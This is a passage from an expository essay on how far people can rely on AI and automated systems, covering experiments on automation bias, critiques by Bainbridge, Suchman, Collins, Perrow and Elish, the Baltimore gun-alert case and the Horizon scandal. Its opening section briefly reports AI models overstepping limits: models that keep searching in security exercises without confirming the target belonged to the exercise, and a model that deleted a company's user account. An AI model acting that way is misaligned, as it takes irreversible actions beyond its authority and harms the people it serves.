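Language models have also solved problems that nobody had solved before. GPT-5.6 Sol had already solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing open problem about networks, when it got its puzzling score on the ARC games. Faisal mentions two later results, OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow and a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that the mathematician Levent Alpöge produced with Claude. The training text cannot have contained these solutions, because nobody had found them yet. Novelty alone therefore does not explain why GPT-5.6 Sol did badly at games that ordinary people can finish.

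Whether the model can check its attempts seems to be a better predictor. It can check whether a step in a proof follows, whether a program passes its tests, and, from the visible result, whether a move in an ARC game was wrong. It can then discard what didn't work and try again. In 2025, ARC Prize described this as a refinement loop and credited it with much of that year's progress. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, calls GPT-6 Astra a genuine advance, but in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026) he expects it to do best where answers can be verified and to have many problems with open-ended tasks.

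An experiment described in R&D World provides some evidence for that expectation. It gave AI agents six days and $3,000 each to do their own research. The agents reviewed the literature, wrote code and ran experiments competently, but they kept pursuing weak hypotheses and made poor use of reviewers' comments. Their papers received scores of "reject" or "strong reject". This is only one experiment, and there is much less evidence about open-ended work than about mathematics because open-ended work is hard to grade.

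A check catches only the errors it tests for. In the security exercises, a model could easily tell whether it had found the flag, but finding it would not have shown that the computer belonged to the exercise. AbstentionBench found a similar weakness in mathematics, where right answers are easy to confirm. A model that has learned to search until it finds an answer may keep searching when the question has none. At least three of the four Claude incidents began in a similar way, when a target had disappeared or the model could not find a flag.

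The harm a wrong attempt can do also matters. A mathematician can throw away fifty failed proofs and keep the one that passes the check, so a model that is usually wrong can still be useful for proofs. The company whose user account Opus 4.7 deleted could not discard the error before it took effect.

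## Experiments on people who rely on automated advice

A person who checks a system's output before acting on it might catch errors that the system cannot detect, and designers of autopilots, hospital alerts and AI agents often rely on this. Psychologists have tested how well this checking works by giving people an aid that is sometimes wrong and counting how often they follow it.

### The work left to the operator

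In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, explained why such checking might fail. She wrote mainly about industrial plants, with examples from aircraft. Designers often automate a plant because they think its operators are unreliable, but they leave the operators the tasks they couldn't work out how to automate. Operators must therefore take over when conditions are abnormal, which is usually when the work is hardest.

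People who supervise automated systems also get little practice at taking over. An experienced operator can bring a process to a new level smoothly with a few actions, while a beginner overshoots and has to correct. This skill fades without use, so someone who has spent years watching an automated plant may be a beginner again when the automation fails. Operators who control a plant by hand also know its current state, and some came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it. A person who has to take over suddenly has no time to do this, and neither does someone who has to answer one question about a distant scene, like the remote worker for the Waymo car.

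Bainbridge cites experiments in which even highly motivated people could not pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which little happened. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. An alarm can monitor the system instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm is broken.

Automation can also hide a developing fault. If a tank has a slow leak, for example, a controller may keep the level steady by opening the inlet further and further. The operator sees a normal level until the inlet is fully open. Bainbridge concluded that automatic systems "should fail obviously".

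She suggested that operators control the plant by hand for a short period each shift, or practise on a simulator. But nobody can simulate an unknown fault, so the training has to teach general strategies. The most successful systems may need the most training, because their operators rarely have to intervene. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) applies her argument to the engineers who try to prevent human error. These engineers treat variation in how people work as a liability, although their own procedures and training would seldom succeed without it.

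Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley named two opposite mistakes in *Humans and Automation* (1997). *Misuse* is relying on automation too much, and *disuse* is neglecting automation that would help. A nurse misuses an alert system by accepting a false "all clear" and disuses it by ignoring every alert because most are false. A warning that reduces one mistake can increase the other, so a good experiment measures both.

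### Missed events and wrong prompts

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published the best-known experiment on automation bias in 1999. Skitka describes it in *Automation*, a report to NASA. Eighty students each made eight simulated flights of about eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a marker on a moving target, and pressed buttons when a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a point on a map. Half of them also had an aid that announced these events and told them what to do. These students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right.

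The aid failed to announce 6 of the 100 events and gave a wrong instruction on another 6. Students with the aid missed 41 percent of the unannounced events (an average of 2.44 out of 6), while students without it missed 3 percent of the same events (0.18 out of 6). Students with the aid also followed 65 percent of the wrong instructions (an average of 3.92 out of 6), although the correct information was on the same screen.

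Overestimating the aid doesn't explain this, because the students thought it announced about 81 percent of events when it actually announced 94 percent. Students who said the aid let them hand over responsibility for a task made more errors of both kinds.

The students with the aid did better overall, handling 88.7 of the 100 events correctly, compared with 83.7 for those without it. They did better on the 88 events where the aid was right (83.0 correct versus 71.9) but worse on the 12 where it was wrong (5.6 versus 11.8). Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) nonetheless treated the results as a reason for alarm about cockpit design.

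Each error by the aid therefore did about four times as much harm as a correct announcement did good. If the students' habits stayed the same, the aid would do more harm than good once it was wrong on more than about one event in five. It was wrong on 12 percent of events in the experiment, so a moderate distribution shift could be enough to make a useful aid harmful.

Professionals make these mistakes too. Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested pilots of modern airliners in a simulator. Telling some of them that they would be held accountable had no significant effect, but pilots who felt accountable, regardless of what they had been told, checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. Some pilots later falsely remembered seeing cues they had expected, so a pilot's account of an accident may be wrong about what was on the display.

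In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists with different levels of experience to rate how suspicious breast X-rays looked, and showed them suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at all three levels of experience chose the correct category about 80 percent of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were right 20 percent of the time, the moderately experienced 25 percent, and the very experienced, a group of only five, 46 percent.

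In a randomised trial in Pakistan, described in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) gave 44 doctors six written cases with suggestions from ChatGPT. For half the doctors, the researchers deliberately put errors into three of the six suggestions. These doctors scored 73 percent for their diagnostic reasoning, and the others scored 85 percent. If the errors had no effect on the three cases with sound advice, they lowered scores on the other three by about 24 percentage points. All the doctors had taken a 20-hour course on using AI, which included how to evaluate its answers critically.

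### Advice about unfamiliar cases

The researchers in these studies planted the errors themselves. Liu, Lai and Tan (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, instead used real programs whose errors came from a distribution shift. One program predicted whether defendants would break the terms of their release before trial, and another predicted whether they would commit another crime within two years. The researchers trained both only on defendants above a minimum age, 25 or 26 depending on the program, and tested them on younger defendants as well. A third program, which guessed people's professions from their biographies, was trained on biographies of at least 281 characters and also tested on shorter ones.

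Almost 1,300 online workers took part in each task. After seeing a few examples, each worker judged ten familiar and ten unfamiliar cases. The table shows how accurate the programs were and how accurate people were without help.

| Task | People, familiar (%) | Program, familiar (%) | People, unfamiliar (%) | Program, unfamiliar (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking release terms | 60.9 | 68.4 | 55.9 | 55.0 |
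| Committing another crime | 60.0 | 65.5 | 54.5 | 56.1 |
| Profession | 63.5 | 84.1 | 68.4 | 76.6 |

On familiar cases, people with the program's help did worse than the program alone in all three tasks. Liu and colleagues expected people to do better than the program on unfamiliar cases, where it made more mistakes. The gap narrowed, but people with help never did significantly better than the program, and on the short biographies they still did significantly worse.

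In the first task, which involved judging defendants, some people evidently followed the program's bad advice on unfamiliar cases. Those who saw its predictions agreed with wrong ones about young defendants more often than people who had no help. They agreed with the program about 10 percentage points less often on young defendants than on others, and were also less likely to agree when it was wrong. But the judgements of people who never saw the predictions showed the same pattern, so the drop is poor evidence that anyone noticed the shift.

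People agreed with the program slightly more often on unfamiliar, short biographies, though the difference was mostly too small to be statistically significant. *You'd Better Stop!*, an experiment by Chiang and Yin (2021), found a clearer difference. *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* (2022) reports that Chiang and Yin's participants relied on a model more when its inputs had shifted, even though it was less accurate on those inputs.

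Reliance can rise after a shift, perhaps because a case that is unfamiliar to the program may also be unfamiliar to its user. People who feel unsure may then look for help without asking whether the program has the same problem. Liu and colleagues suggest something similar for the biographies, since a short text may leave a reader less confident. This explanation is only a guess, and people working alone were in fact more accurate on the short biographies than on the long ones.

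Liu and colleagues also tested whether explanations helped. Some participants saw colours marking which facts counted for or against a prediction. Others could change a defendant's age or delete a word from a biography and watch how the prediction changed. The interactive version made the programs for judging defendants seem more useful, but it did not make participants more accurate or less likely to agree with wrong predictions. In the first task, people who used the interactive version were more likely to name age as a main reason for their decisions and less likely to name prior convictions, which were a better guide.

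An explanation shows which facts a program used, but a user still has to know whether those facts mean the same thing in a new group. This was hard even with familiar cases. One participant in a pilot study could not see why the program treated a violent offence as a sign that a defendant would keep to the terms of release. The researchers suggest that people may be more careful after a serious charge. Users who reject every rule that looks odd will therefore reject some good ones.

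A direct warning worked better. In *Warnings and Endorsements*, DosSantos DiSorbo, Ferreira and colleagues asked people to correct an algorithm's numerical predictions. The ideal correction was larger for cases outside the range of the training data, but people tended to correct familiar and unfamiliar cases by amounts that were too similar. For example, if the best corrections were 10 for a familiar case and 50 for an unfamiliar one, people might choose 25 and 35. When they saw both kinds of case mixed together, their answers were 143 to 176 percent further from the ideal than when they saw only one kind.

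A message that flagged unfamiliar cases reduced this distance by 35 percent, one that endorsed familiar cases reduced it by 28 percent, and using both reduced it by 49 percent. This is a large gain, but it probably does not solve the problem completely. If the original distance was about two and a half times what it should have been, halving it would still leave it roughly a quarter too large. The messages in *Warnings and Endorsements* depended on a simple check of whether a value lay outside the training range. A warning system for X-rays or text would make mistakes, and a missed warning might reassure the user.

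The content of a warning probably also matters. In the user study from *Reliable and Trustworthy Machine Learning for Health Using Dataset Shift Detection* (2021), people trusted a medical result less when a low score indicated that the input was unlike the training data. But Suresh, Lao and Liccardi (2020), in *Misplaced Trust*, found that people trusted wrong recommendations even when told that the system was not confident. The first study measured what people said they would trust and do, which is easier to change than their actual behavior.

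### Good advice that people reject

People can also give up on a useful system after seeing it make a mistake, a tendency called *algorithm aversion*. Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues demonstrated it in *Algorithm Aversion* (2015). Participants chose whether to tie their pay to a statistical model's forecasts or to a person's, often their own. Those who had watched the model make forecasts were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it do better than the person. They lost confidence in the model more quickly than in a human who made similar mistakes.

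A difference in tasks can explain the apparent conflict between this result and the flight experiment, where students kept following an aid they knew to be unreliable. Dietvorst's participants compared records of past forecasts and made one deliberate choice. The students had to respond to a prompt within seconds while steering, and following it was easiest. People can therefore have a low opinion of a system and still rely on it too much when they are busy.

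In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues combined the results of 106 experiments. People with AI help usually did better than people alone, but on average the combination did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The losses were mainly in tasks where people chose between options, and there were signs of a gain in tasks where they created something, such as a text. When people were better than the AI, the combination tended to beat both, but when the AI was better, adding a person tended to lower accuracy.

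An example shows why it is so hard for a person and a program together to outperform the better of the two. Suppose the person answers 80 percent of yes-or-no questions correctly, the program answers 90 percent correctly, and their errors are independent. Out of 100 questions, both are right on 72, only the person is right on 8, and only the program is right on 18. A person who overrules the program on half of the 8 and a quarter of the 18 has some ability to spot its mistakes, but the pair gets 72 + 4 + 13.5 = 89.5 right, slightly fewer than the program's 90.

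Now suppose that a shift lowers the program's accuracy to 70 percent and the person doesn't notice. Both are right on 56 questions, only the person on 24 and only the program on 14. With the same habits, the pair gets 56 + 12 + 10.5 = 78.5 right, fewer than the 80 the person would get alone. The person is now more accurate than the program, but can't benefit from that without knowing that the situation has changed.

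People may be less likely to check a very good system. Dell'Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, argues that people have less reason to make an effort as an AI improves. For example, if a check takes five minutes and an uncaught error wastes an hour, checking is worthwhile only if the AI is wrong more than once in twelve cases. It is therefore sensible to stop checking a system that errs once in fifty cases, but not if its error rate later rises above one in twelve.

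For an experiment, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 job applications. The recruiters had to judge the applicants' mathematical ability, and the applicants' real scores came from an international test of adults (Collins 2024, *Human-AI collaboration*). Recruiters with the better AI put in less effort and made less accurate judgements than those with a worse one. So a better AI does not always produce better decisions, although a company could respond by using the better AI without the recruiters.

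### Getting people to check

Telling people to be careful often has little effect. In a second flight experiment, Skitka varied the training of 144 students, some of whom flew alone and some in pairs. Students with the usual instructions followed an average of 3.84 of six wrong prompts. Students told they must verify every prompt followed 3.31, which was not a significant improvement. Adding the word "Verify" to each prompt did not help, and neither did a second crew member. Only explaining the two kinds of error and how to avoid them clearly helped, lowering the average to 2.59. None of these measures reduced the number of events that students missed.

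Events that the aid fails to announce are probably harder to deal with than wrong prompts, because a wrong prompt gives the user something to compare with the gauges. To catch an event the aid has missed, the user has to keep watching everything, which the aid was meant to make unnecessary.

Another approach is to make people think before they see or accept the advice. Zana Buçinca and colleagues (2021) called such measures *cognitive forcing functions* in *To Trust or to Think*. In their experiment on choosing healthier ingredients for meals, some participants had to decide for themselves first, some had to ask for the AI's suggestion, and some had to wait for it. Together, these designs reduced overreliance compared with showing a suggestion and an explanation at once. But participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. The designs also mainly helped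 people who enjoy demanding mental work, so they may be least effective for people who are unlikely to check the advice.

How a system states its uncertainty can also matter. Cao, Liu and Huang (2024), in *Designing for Appropriate Reliance*, found that showing calibrated uncertainty was not enough by itself, and that it worked better as a frequency, such as "wrong in 30 of 100 cases like this". Srinivasan (2025), in *Adjust for Trust*, showed users reasons for the advice when their current trust in the system was low and reasons against it when their trust was high. This reduced inappropriate reliance by up to 38 percent in tests with lay people answering science questions and doctors making diagnoses. This approach also addresses disuse, which a general warning could make worse.

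For systems that write text, the main obstacle may be the effort of checking their answers. Passi, Dhanorkar and Vorvoreanu (2024) reviewed the research for Microsoft and found that overreliance fell when explanations made an answer easier to verify, when the system expressed uncertainty, or when it pointed out problems in its own answer. They warn that such measures can also increase overreliance, so developers need to test them on the intended users. Getting a system to express uncertainty also depends on its ability to detect its own errors, and AbstentionBench showed that language models often answer questions they should decline.

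### Loss of skill

Bainbridge predicted that people would lose skills they no longer used. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) report some evidence of this in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. They studied four Polish centres that had begun to use AI to spot adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and continued to do some without AI. In the three months before the centres introduced AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of patients. In the three months after, they found at least one in 22.4 percent of the patients they examined without it.

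The 95 percent confidence interval for the drop runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance is unlikely to explain it. But the centres also did more colonoscopies in the second period (1,382, up from 795), so the doctors may have been more rushed. The detection rate with AI in the second period was 25.3 percent, which was also lower than the rate before AI was introduced. Since AI normally helps doctors find more adenomas, this suggests that the patients or working conditions had changed. The study had no comparison group of doctors who had never used AI. It justifies further investigation, but it does not show that AI caused the whole drop or any particular share of it.

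The evidence for office work is weaker. Undark's *Are We Offloading Critical Thinking to Chatbots?* (2025) describes a Microsoft survey in which workers who had more confidence in generative AI reported less critical thinking. People may reasonably think less about tasks that a program does well, and a one-time survey can't show whether they could still do the work without it. Knowledge at Wharton's *Should AI Nudge You or Tell You What to Do* gives the example of a loan officer who gets used to good recommendations and then struggles with an unusual application that the AI was not trained to handle. To measure a loss of skill, researchers would have to take the AI away and test people on cases they used to handle well.

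People may also learn a system's mistakes. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, ran three experiments in a medical setting and found that warnings reduced how much people adopted an AI's biases. If users absorb an error this way, switching the system off will not immediately remove it.

### From the laboratory to daily work

Some features of these experiments probably exaggerate the problem. Online workers, not judges, assessed the defendants, and the typical participant finished in under ten minutes. In practice, an experienced clinician can ask a colleague or order another test. Professionals also have more to lose from a mistake, although the pilots and radiologists still made many errors.

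Other features of these experiments may make people look more careful than they would be at work. Dratsch's radiologists received wrong suggestions for 30 percent of the later X-rays, and the doctors in Pakistan for half their cases. Errors that frequent give people a fair chance of noticing that the advice is unreliable. In daily use, a system may be right for months, so its users may stop checking before the first serious error. Participants also usually see a new warning for less than an hour, while a nurse who has to dismiss the same message forty times a day may stop reading it.

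Workplace trials avoid some of these difficulties. MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings* (2025) describes disappointing results when the economist Alex Moehring and colleagues gave AI to human fact-checkers and radiologists. By contrast, patients in the randomised study of sepsis alerts at MetroHealth did better when staff could see the alerts. But an average benefit doesn't show what staff do when an alert is wrong. Researchers cannot ethically plant dangerous errors in real patients' care, so they have to wait for the system to make errors by itself, and they are least likely to record silent failures.

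## Sociological and ethical criticism of reliance on computers

The experiments in the last section began after someone had decided to use the machine. Sociologists and ethicists study that decision, the unnoticed work people do to make a machine seem competent, and how people divide the blame when it fails.

### Decisions that belong to people

In the mid-1960s Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist, mostly by turning people's statements into questions. It did not understand what they typed. His secretary had watched him build it, yet she asked him to leave the room while she talked to it. Some psychiatrists hoped that a computer could one day handle several hundred patients an hour.

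These reactions alarmed Weizenbaum, who responded in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976). Front Porch Republic's *When Humans Prefer a Machine* (2025) quotes his view that a computer could feasibly interview psychiatric patients and produce profiles of them. He asked whether it should, and argued that some acts of thought "ought to be attempted only by humans", however intelligent machines became. Just Tech's *Computer Power and Human Reason*, a summary of the book, explains that he distinguished deciding, a calculation that somebody could eventually program, from choosing, which takes judgement that draws on emotions as well as facts.

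He objected most to computers in roles that call for respect and understanding between people, such as judge or therapist. He also had a more practical worry about large programs that many people had patched over the years. No one understood such a program as a whole, so officials could follow its output without knowing the assumptions built into it, and then say the computer had decided.

Weizenbaum's moral argument doesn't depend on how well computers perform, so better computers cannot refute it. But keeping computers out of a role can also harm people. Heinz and colleagues (2025) tested Therabot, a therapy chatbot, in a randomised trial with 210 adults. Symptoms of depression fell by an average of 51 percent among the depressed users, a larger drop than among people on a waiting list. The trial compared the chatbot with no treatment rather than with a human therapist, and staff monitored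 the conversations for signs of danger. Still, Weizenbaum's argument does little to help the many people who want a therapist and can't get one.

### What a photocopier could sense

Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, studied a large photocopier that users had called "too complicated". Xerox researchers had attached a computer meant to guide people through each job. Suchman filmed people using it for the first time and described what happened in *Plans and Situated Actions* (1985), a report she turned into a book in 1987.

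The user answered questions about the originals and the copies wanted, and the program chose a plan for the job and showed instructions one screen at a time. The last instruction on each screen called for an action that the copier could detect, such as closing a cover, which brought up the next screen. The designers assumed that anyone who did the last thing on a screen had understood and done everything before it.

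Many of the users worked in pairs, so they explained to each other what they thought was happening. Suchman transcribed the tapes in four columns: what the users did that the copier could not detect, what it could detect, what it showed them, and the designers' reason for showing it. A human viewer could follow the users mainly from the first column, which held their questions, their guesses and the instructions they read aloud. The copier detected only a small part of what the users did.

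If a user misread an instruction in the middle of a screen, the program could not detect the mistake. It displayed the next screen as usual, which implied that the user had done everything correctly. For example, someone who closed the cover without putting a document under it could be told to go on to the next step. A human teacher would probably have noticed. Suchman cites research in which teachers gave short instructions at first and added detail when the learner seemed confused. This also worked by telephone, because the teacher could still hear how the learner was doing.

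Suchman's tapes show that good instructions are not enough if a system cannot detect that someone has misunderstood them. They can't establish how often the help system failed, because she chose tasks that she knew gave new users trouble. Many present-day systems gather more information through cameras and microphones, but a sepsis program that reads only the medical record still has no access to what a nurse sees at the bedside.

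### Users who repair the machine's mistakes

The sociologist Harry Collins argued in *Artificial Experts* (1990) that people make machines look cleverer than they are. A calculator converts a height of 69 inches to 175.26 centimetres, but someone filling in a form will write 175, because nobody's height is stable to a tenth of a millimetre. People make such corrections so easily that they credit the calculator with the whole task. In *Artifictional Intelligence* (2018), Collins warned that people surrendering to stupid computers was a greater danger than computers becoming superintelligent.

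Collins has since applied the argument to language models. In *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge* (2024), he accepts that these models handle language startlingly well, but objects that they produce fabrications as fluently as facts. In *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse* (2026), Collins and Thorne argue that a model's apparent understanding comes from what people have written. Their main example is the Monty Hall puzzle, in which a contestant picks one of three doors and the host opens another that has no prize behind it. Switching to the last door raises the chance of winning from one third to two thirds. In 2023 ChatGPT failed on a version that Colin Fraser had altered so that the famous answer no longer made sense.

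About a year later, models could solve the altered puzzle. Collins and Thorne attribute this to new text about the puzzle or to developers' manual corrections, not to better reasoning. They then wrote another version, which a panel of models answered very differently from a panel of people, and predicted that the models would soon catch up in the same way.

Given the later results described above, the claim that users supply the understanding is no longer credible as a general account of what the best models can do. GPT-6 Astra learned unfamiliar games more efficiently than most people, and models have proved theorems whose proofs were not in any text. Software counted the moves in the games and checked many of the proofs, so nobody was silently repairing the answers.

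In much everyday use, people still catch the computer's errors. In a study of chatbot conversations, Pütz found that chatbots use feedback from their human partners to deal with misunderstandings. If a user types "no, the other invoice" and then gets the right one, the user found the error and the chatbot only corrected it, though the user may remember only that the chatbot found the invoice. An AI agent that works alone for hours has no partner to give this feedback, so its record in supervised chats may not predict well how it will perform.

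Collins and Thorne also argue that important knowledge at the frontier of science is spoken and never written down. Collins once sent physicists a professional-looking paper that attacked the standard way of detecting gravitational waves. They decided not to follow it up for reasons that included its style, its unfamiliar journal, and its author's limited record of achievement. A model with web access could check several of these, including the author's record, but it would have more trouble with what the physicists had learned from years of conversation, such as how much self-citation is too much.

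### Counting deaths

In *Computer-Related Accidental Death* (1994), Donald MacKenzie, a sociologist at Edinburgh, estimated that computer-related accidents had killed about 1,100 people worldwide by the end of 1992, plus or minus 1,000. More than 90 percent of these deaths involved problems in how people and computers interacted. Physical faults, such as electromagnetic interference, accounted for about 4 percent and software errors for about 3 percent.

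One event can dominate a count of computer-related deaths. In 1988 the crew of the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. The ship's computer correctly showed the aircraft climbing, but the crew believed it was descending to attack.

The categories are also less distinct than they appear from the percentages. Most of the deaths counted under software errors occurred in 1991, when a Patriot missile battery in Saudi Arabia failed to intercept an Iraqi missile that killed 28 American soldiers. The battery's clock had a small rounding error that grew while the computer ran. The designers had expected crews to move the battery often and run it for only a few hours at a time, but this one had been running for about 100 hours. The failure therefore involved both a software bug and a wrong assumption about how the battery would be used.

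MacKenzie relied largely on published reports, which probably missed many deaths in factories and hospitals. He also had no figures for how much people used computers, so he could not calculate a death rate, and his total leaves out any lives that computers saved. He suggested that the record might be fairly good partly because people feared computer failures and took precautions. If so, a good record could lead people to relax those precautions, and the record could then get worse.

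MacKenzie had already studied who trusts a technology most. For *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), a history of nuclear missile guidance, he interviewed the guidance systems' designers, people in the organisations that depended on the systems, and outside critics. The designers knew the awkward details and had some doubts. Critics committed to rival weapons, such as bombers, had many doubts. People who supported the missiles but had not produced the evidence about them had the fewest. This last group falls between the other two in distance from the work, so a graph of uncertainty against distance dips in the middle. MacKenzie called this dip the "certainty trough".

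Buyers and managers are often in this middle group, and they usually decide how far an organisation will rely on a system. But builders are not always more doubtful. In *Seductive Simulations?* (2005), Myanna Lahsen found that some climate modellers were too attached to their own models, and that other atmospheric scientists saw those models' weaknesses more clearly.

### Accidents that nobody can design away

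Charles Perrow, a sociologist at Yale, argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will have serious accidents however careful people are. His main example was the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. The operators thought the valve had closed because a light on the control panel had gone out, but this meant only that the valve had received the command to close. Another instrument indicated too much water, so the operators cut back the emergency cooling.

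Perrow thought two properties made such accidents inevitable. One is *interactive complexity*, where parts affect each other in ways designers didn't plan and operators can't see at the time. The other is *tight coupling*, where each step follows quickly from the last, leaving little time to stop or try something else. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so its staff can usually correct a mistake the following week. In a system with both properties, small faults will sooner or later combine and spread before anyone understands them. Adding safety devices may not help, because each device creates new interactions. Perrow wanted society to abandon nuclear power but keep and improve air travel.

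Researchers at Berkeley replied that some organisations run dangerous, tightly coupled systems with very few accidents. Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987), in *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*, studied American aircraft carriers, where crews land jets on a moving deck within about a minute of each other. The crews trained constantly and checked each other's work. In an emergency, authority passed to whoever knew most about the problem, and even a junior sailor could stop a landing.

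Scott Sagan tested both theories on the history of American nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He found many close calls in an organisation that had strong reasons to be careful. On 28 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, radar operators in New Jersey mistakenly reported a missile heading from Cuba towards Florida. A satellite had come over the horizon just as someone was running a test tape that simulated such an attack.

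Sagan's evidence favours Perrow but doesn't settle the dispute. An organisation with no accidents may have been lucky, and it is easy to call a system complex and tightly coupled after it fails. The Berkeley findings may also apply less well to software that changes often. Carrier crews practise for months on equipment that changes little, whereas Waymo's school-bus failures began when a new prediction method triggered an old rule.

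### Who gets the blame

Investigators at first put much of the blame for Three Mile Island on the operators. M. C. Elish, an anthropologist, considers this a common pattern. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she compares the human operator to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. In a "moral crumple zone", the nearest person takes the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the technology's reputation. She also discusses the Air France crash of 2009, in which ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot switched itself off and the pilots stalled the aircraft.

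After the crash in Tempe, prosecutors charged the safety driver and not Uber. Elish's idea also has some experimental support. *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (Awad et al., 2020) reports that people assigned blame this way when they judged crashes in which a human and a machine shared control. The operator may still deserve some of the blame, as the Tempe driver did for looking towards a phone, and Elish's idea gives no rule for deciding how much.

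### The gun alert in Baltimore County

On 20 October 2025, Omnilert software that searches school camera footage for guns flagged Taki Allen, a student outside Kenwood High School in Maryland. He had been eating Doritos with friends after football practice. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives the timeline. The alert went out at 7:04 p.m., and by 7:06 safety staff and a police representative had reviewed and cancelled it. At 7:17 the principal reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct. The first officer arrived at 7:23. Allen told The Banner, a Baltimore news site, that police pointed guns at him, handcuffed him and found only the crisp packet.

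According to The Banner, the principal had opened the alert from a text message, watched the video and enlarged the picture. Maryland's Inspector General for Education investigated and found that zooming in on a phone could cause a user to overlook the cancellation message. The principal noticed the message only after police had cleared the school grounds.

Human reviewers had caught the software's mistake within two minutes, but the process failed because it assumed that anyone who saw the alert would also see its cancellation. The principal received alerts only for awareness, yet this gave a false alarm a second route to the police. Perrow would expect an added safeguard to create this kind of problem. WMAR-2 News' *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color* reports another finding, that the district loses control over alerts once police are involved.

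Four students sued on 17 November 2026, alleging that more than 99 percent of the district's alerts were false positives (Matthews 2026, *What is Omnilalert?*). The inspector general reported that Omnilert's monitoring had filtered out 96 percent of the objects the software first flagged, and that fewer than 1 percent of the alerts that reached the district required a call to police. Some of the others showed replica weapons or objects worth a second look. Guns are rare at schools, so even a good detector will produce mostly false alarms there.

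The lawsuit also alleges that the software gave a 90 percent probability that a gun was present. Even if it did, one wrong answer at 90 percent doesn't prove that the software was poorly calibrated.

The inspector general found no racial bias, reasoning that the software detects objects and does not use race as an input. Allen's grandfather was not convinced. Such a system can still make more mistakes about one group than another, and only a comparison of error rates between groups would show whether this one does.

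Omnilert and the district both said the technology had worked as intended, and the district responded mainly by retraining staff. This fits Elish's account, although the lawsuit may shift some of the blame. The suit names the company, the county and the school board as well as individual officials, according to the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law's *Omnilert Litigation*. Omnilert also faces a lawsuit over the opposite error, from a student injured in a fatal school shooting in Nashville in January 2025 who alleges that its software failed to detect the gun.

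### The presumption that computers work

English courts presume a computer was operating correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary, as the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) explains. Until 2000, prosecutors had to show a computer had been working properly before they could use its records. The Law Gazette reports that the Post Office lobbied against this rule, and that the Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, recommended its repeal in 1997. The commission had accepted that most computer errors are obvious at once or come from wrong data, and so assumed that silent failures were rare.

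The Post Office introduced an accounting system called Horizon in its branches, and when Horizon showed a shortfall, it held the subpostmaster who ran the branch responsible. Between 1999 and 2015, according to the Law Gazette, courts convicted more than 900 subpostmasters of theft, fraud or false accounting on evidence from the faulty system. The High Court found Horizon unreliable in 2019. Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* describes the 2024 Act of Parliament that quashed most of the remaining convictions.

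The scholars' email discussion *human error & the infallible computer* (Rae, Lana and McCarty, 2024) connects the Horizon scandal with Brian Cantwell Smith's argument about incomplete models. The scandal is not a good example of that argument, because Horizon had ordinary bugs that appeared in routine work. In 2015, a screen froze while a subpostmaster was recording a transfer of £8,000. She pressed Enter several times, and Horizon recorded £32,000.

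The scandal is a better example of the certainty trough. Engineers at Fujitsu, which built Horizon, kept a log of known errors while Post Office managers insisted that the system was robust. The presumption made this gap more harmful because defendants had to produce evidence that the computer was faulty, but Fujitsu and the Post Office held the records that could have shown it.

The ministry blames people more than the current rule, attributing the miscarriages of justice to "deliberate failures to properly interrogate and disclose evidence" in a statement quoted by BCS, the professional body for computing. This is partly right, since prosecutors could often satisfy the old rule with a signed certificate, and a confident witness might have signed one for Horizon. But the old rule at least required someone to vouch for the computer. The academic project Probable Futures proposes replacing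 the presumption with three levels of scrutiny, so that complex probabilistic systems would be examined more closely than regulated devices that follow fixed rules.

### Formulas against experts

Whether relying on a machine is a mistake also depends on how well people would do without it. In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared experts with simple statistical formulas on questions such as whether a prisoner would reoffend. The formulas did at least as well as the experts in all but one. Grove and colleagues combined 136 studies in *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (2000) and found the formulas about 10 percent more accurate on average. Depending on the method of analysis, the formulas did substantially better in 33 to 47 percent of the studies, and the experts in 6 to 16 percent.

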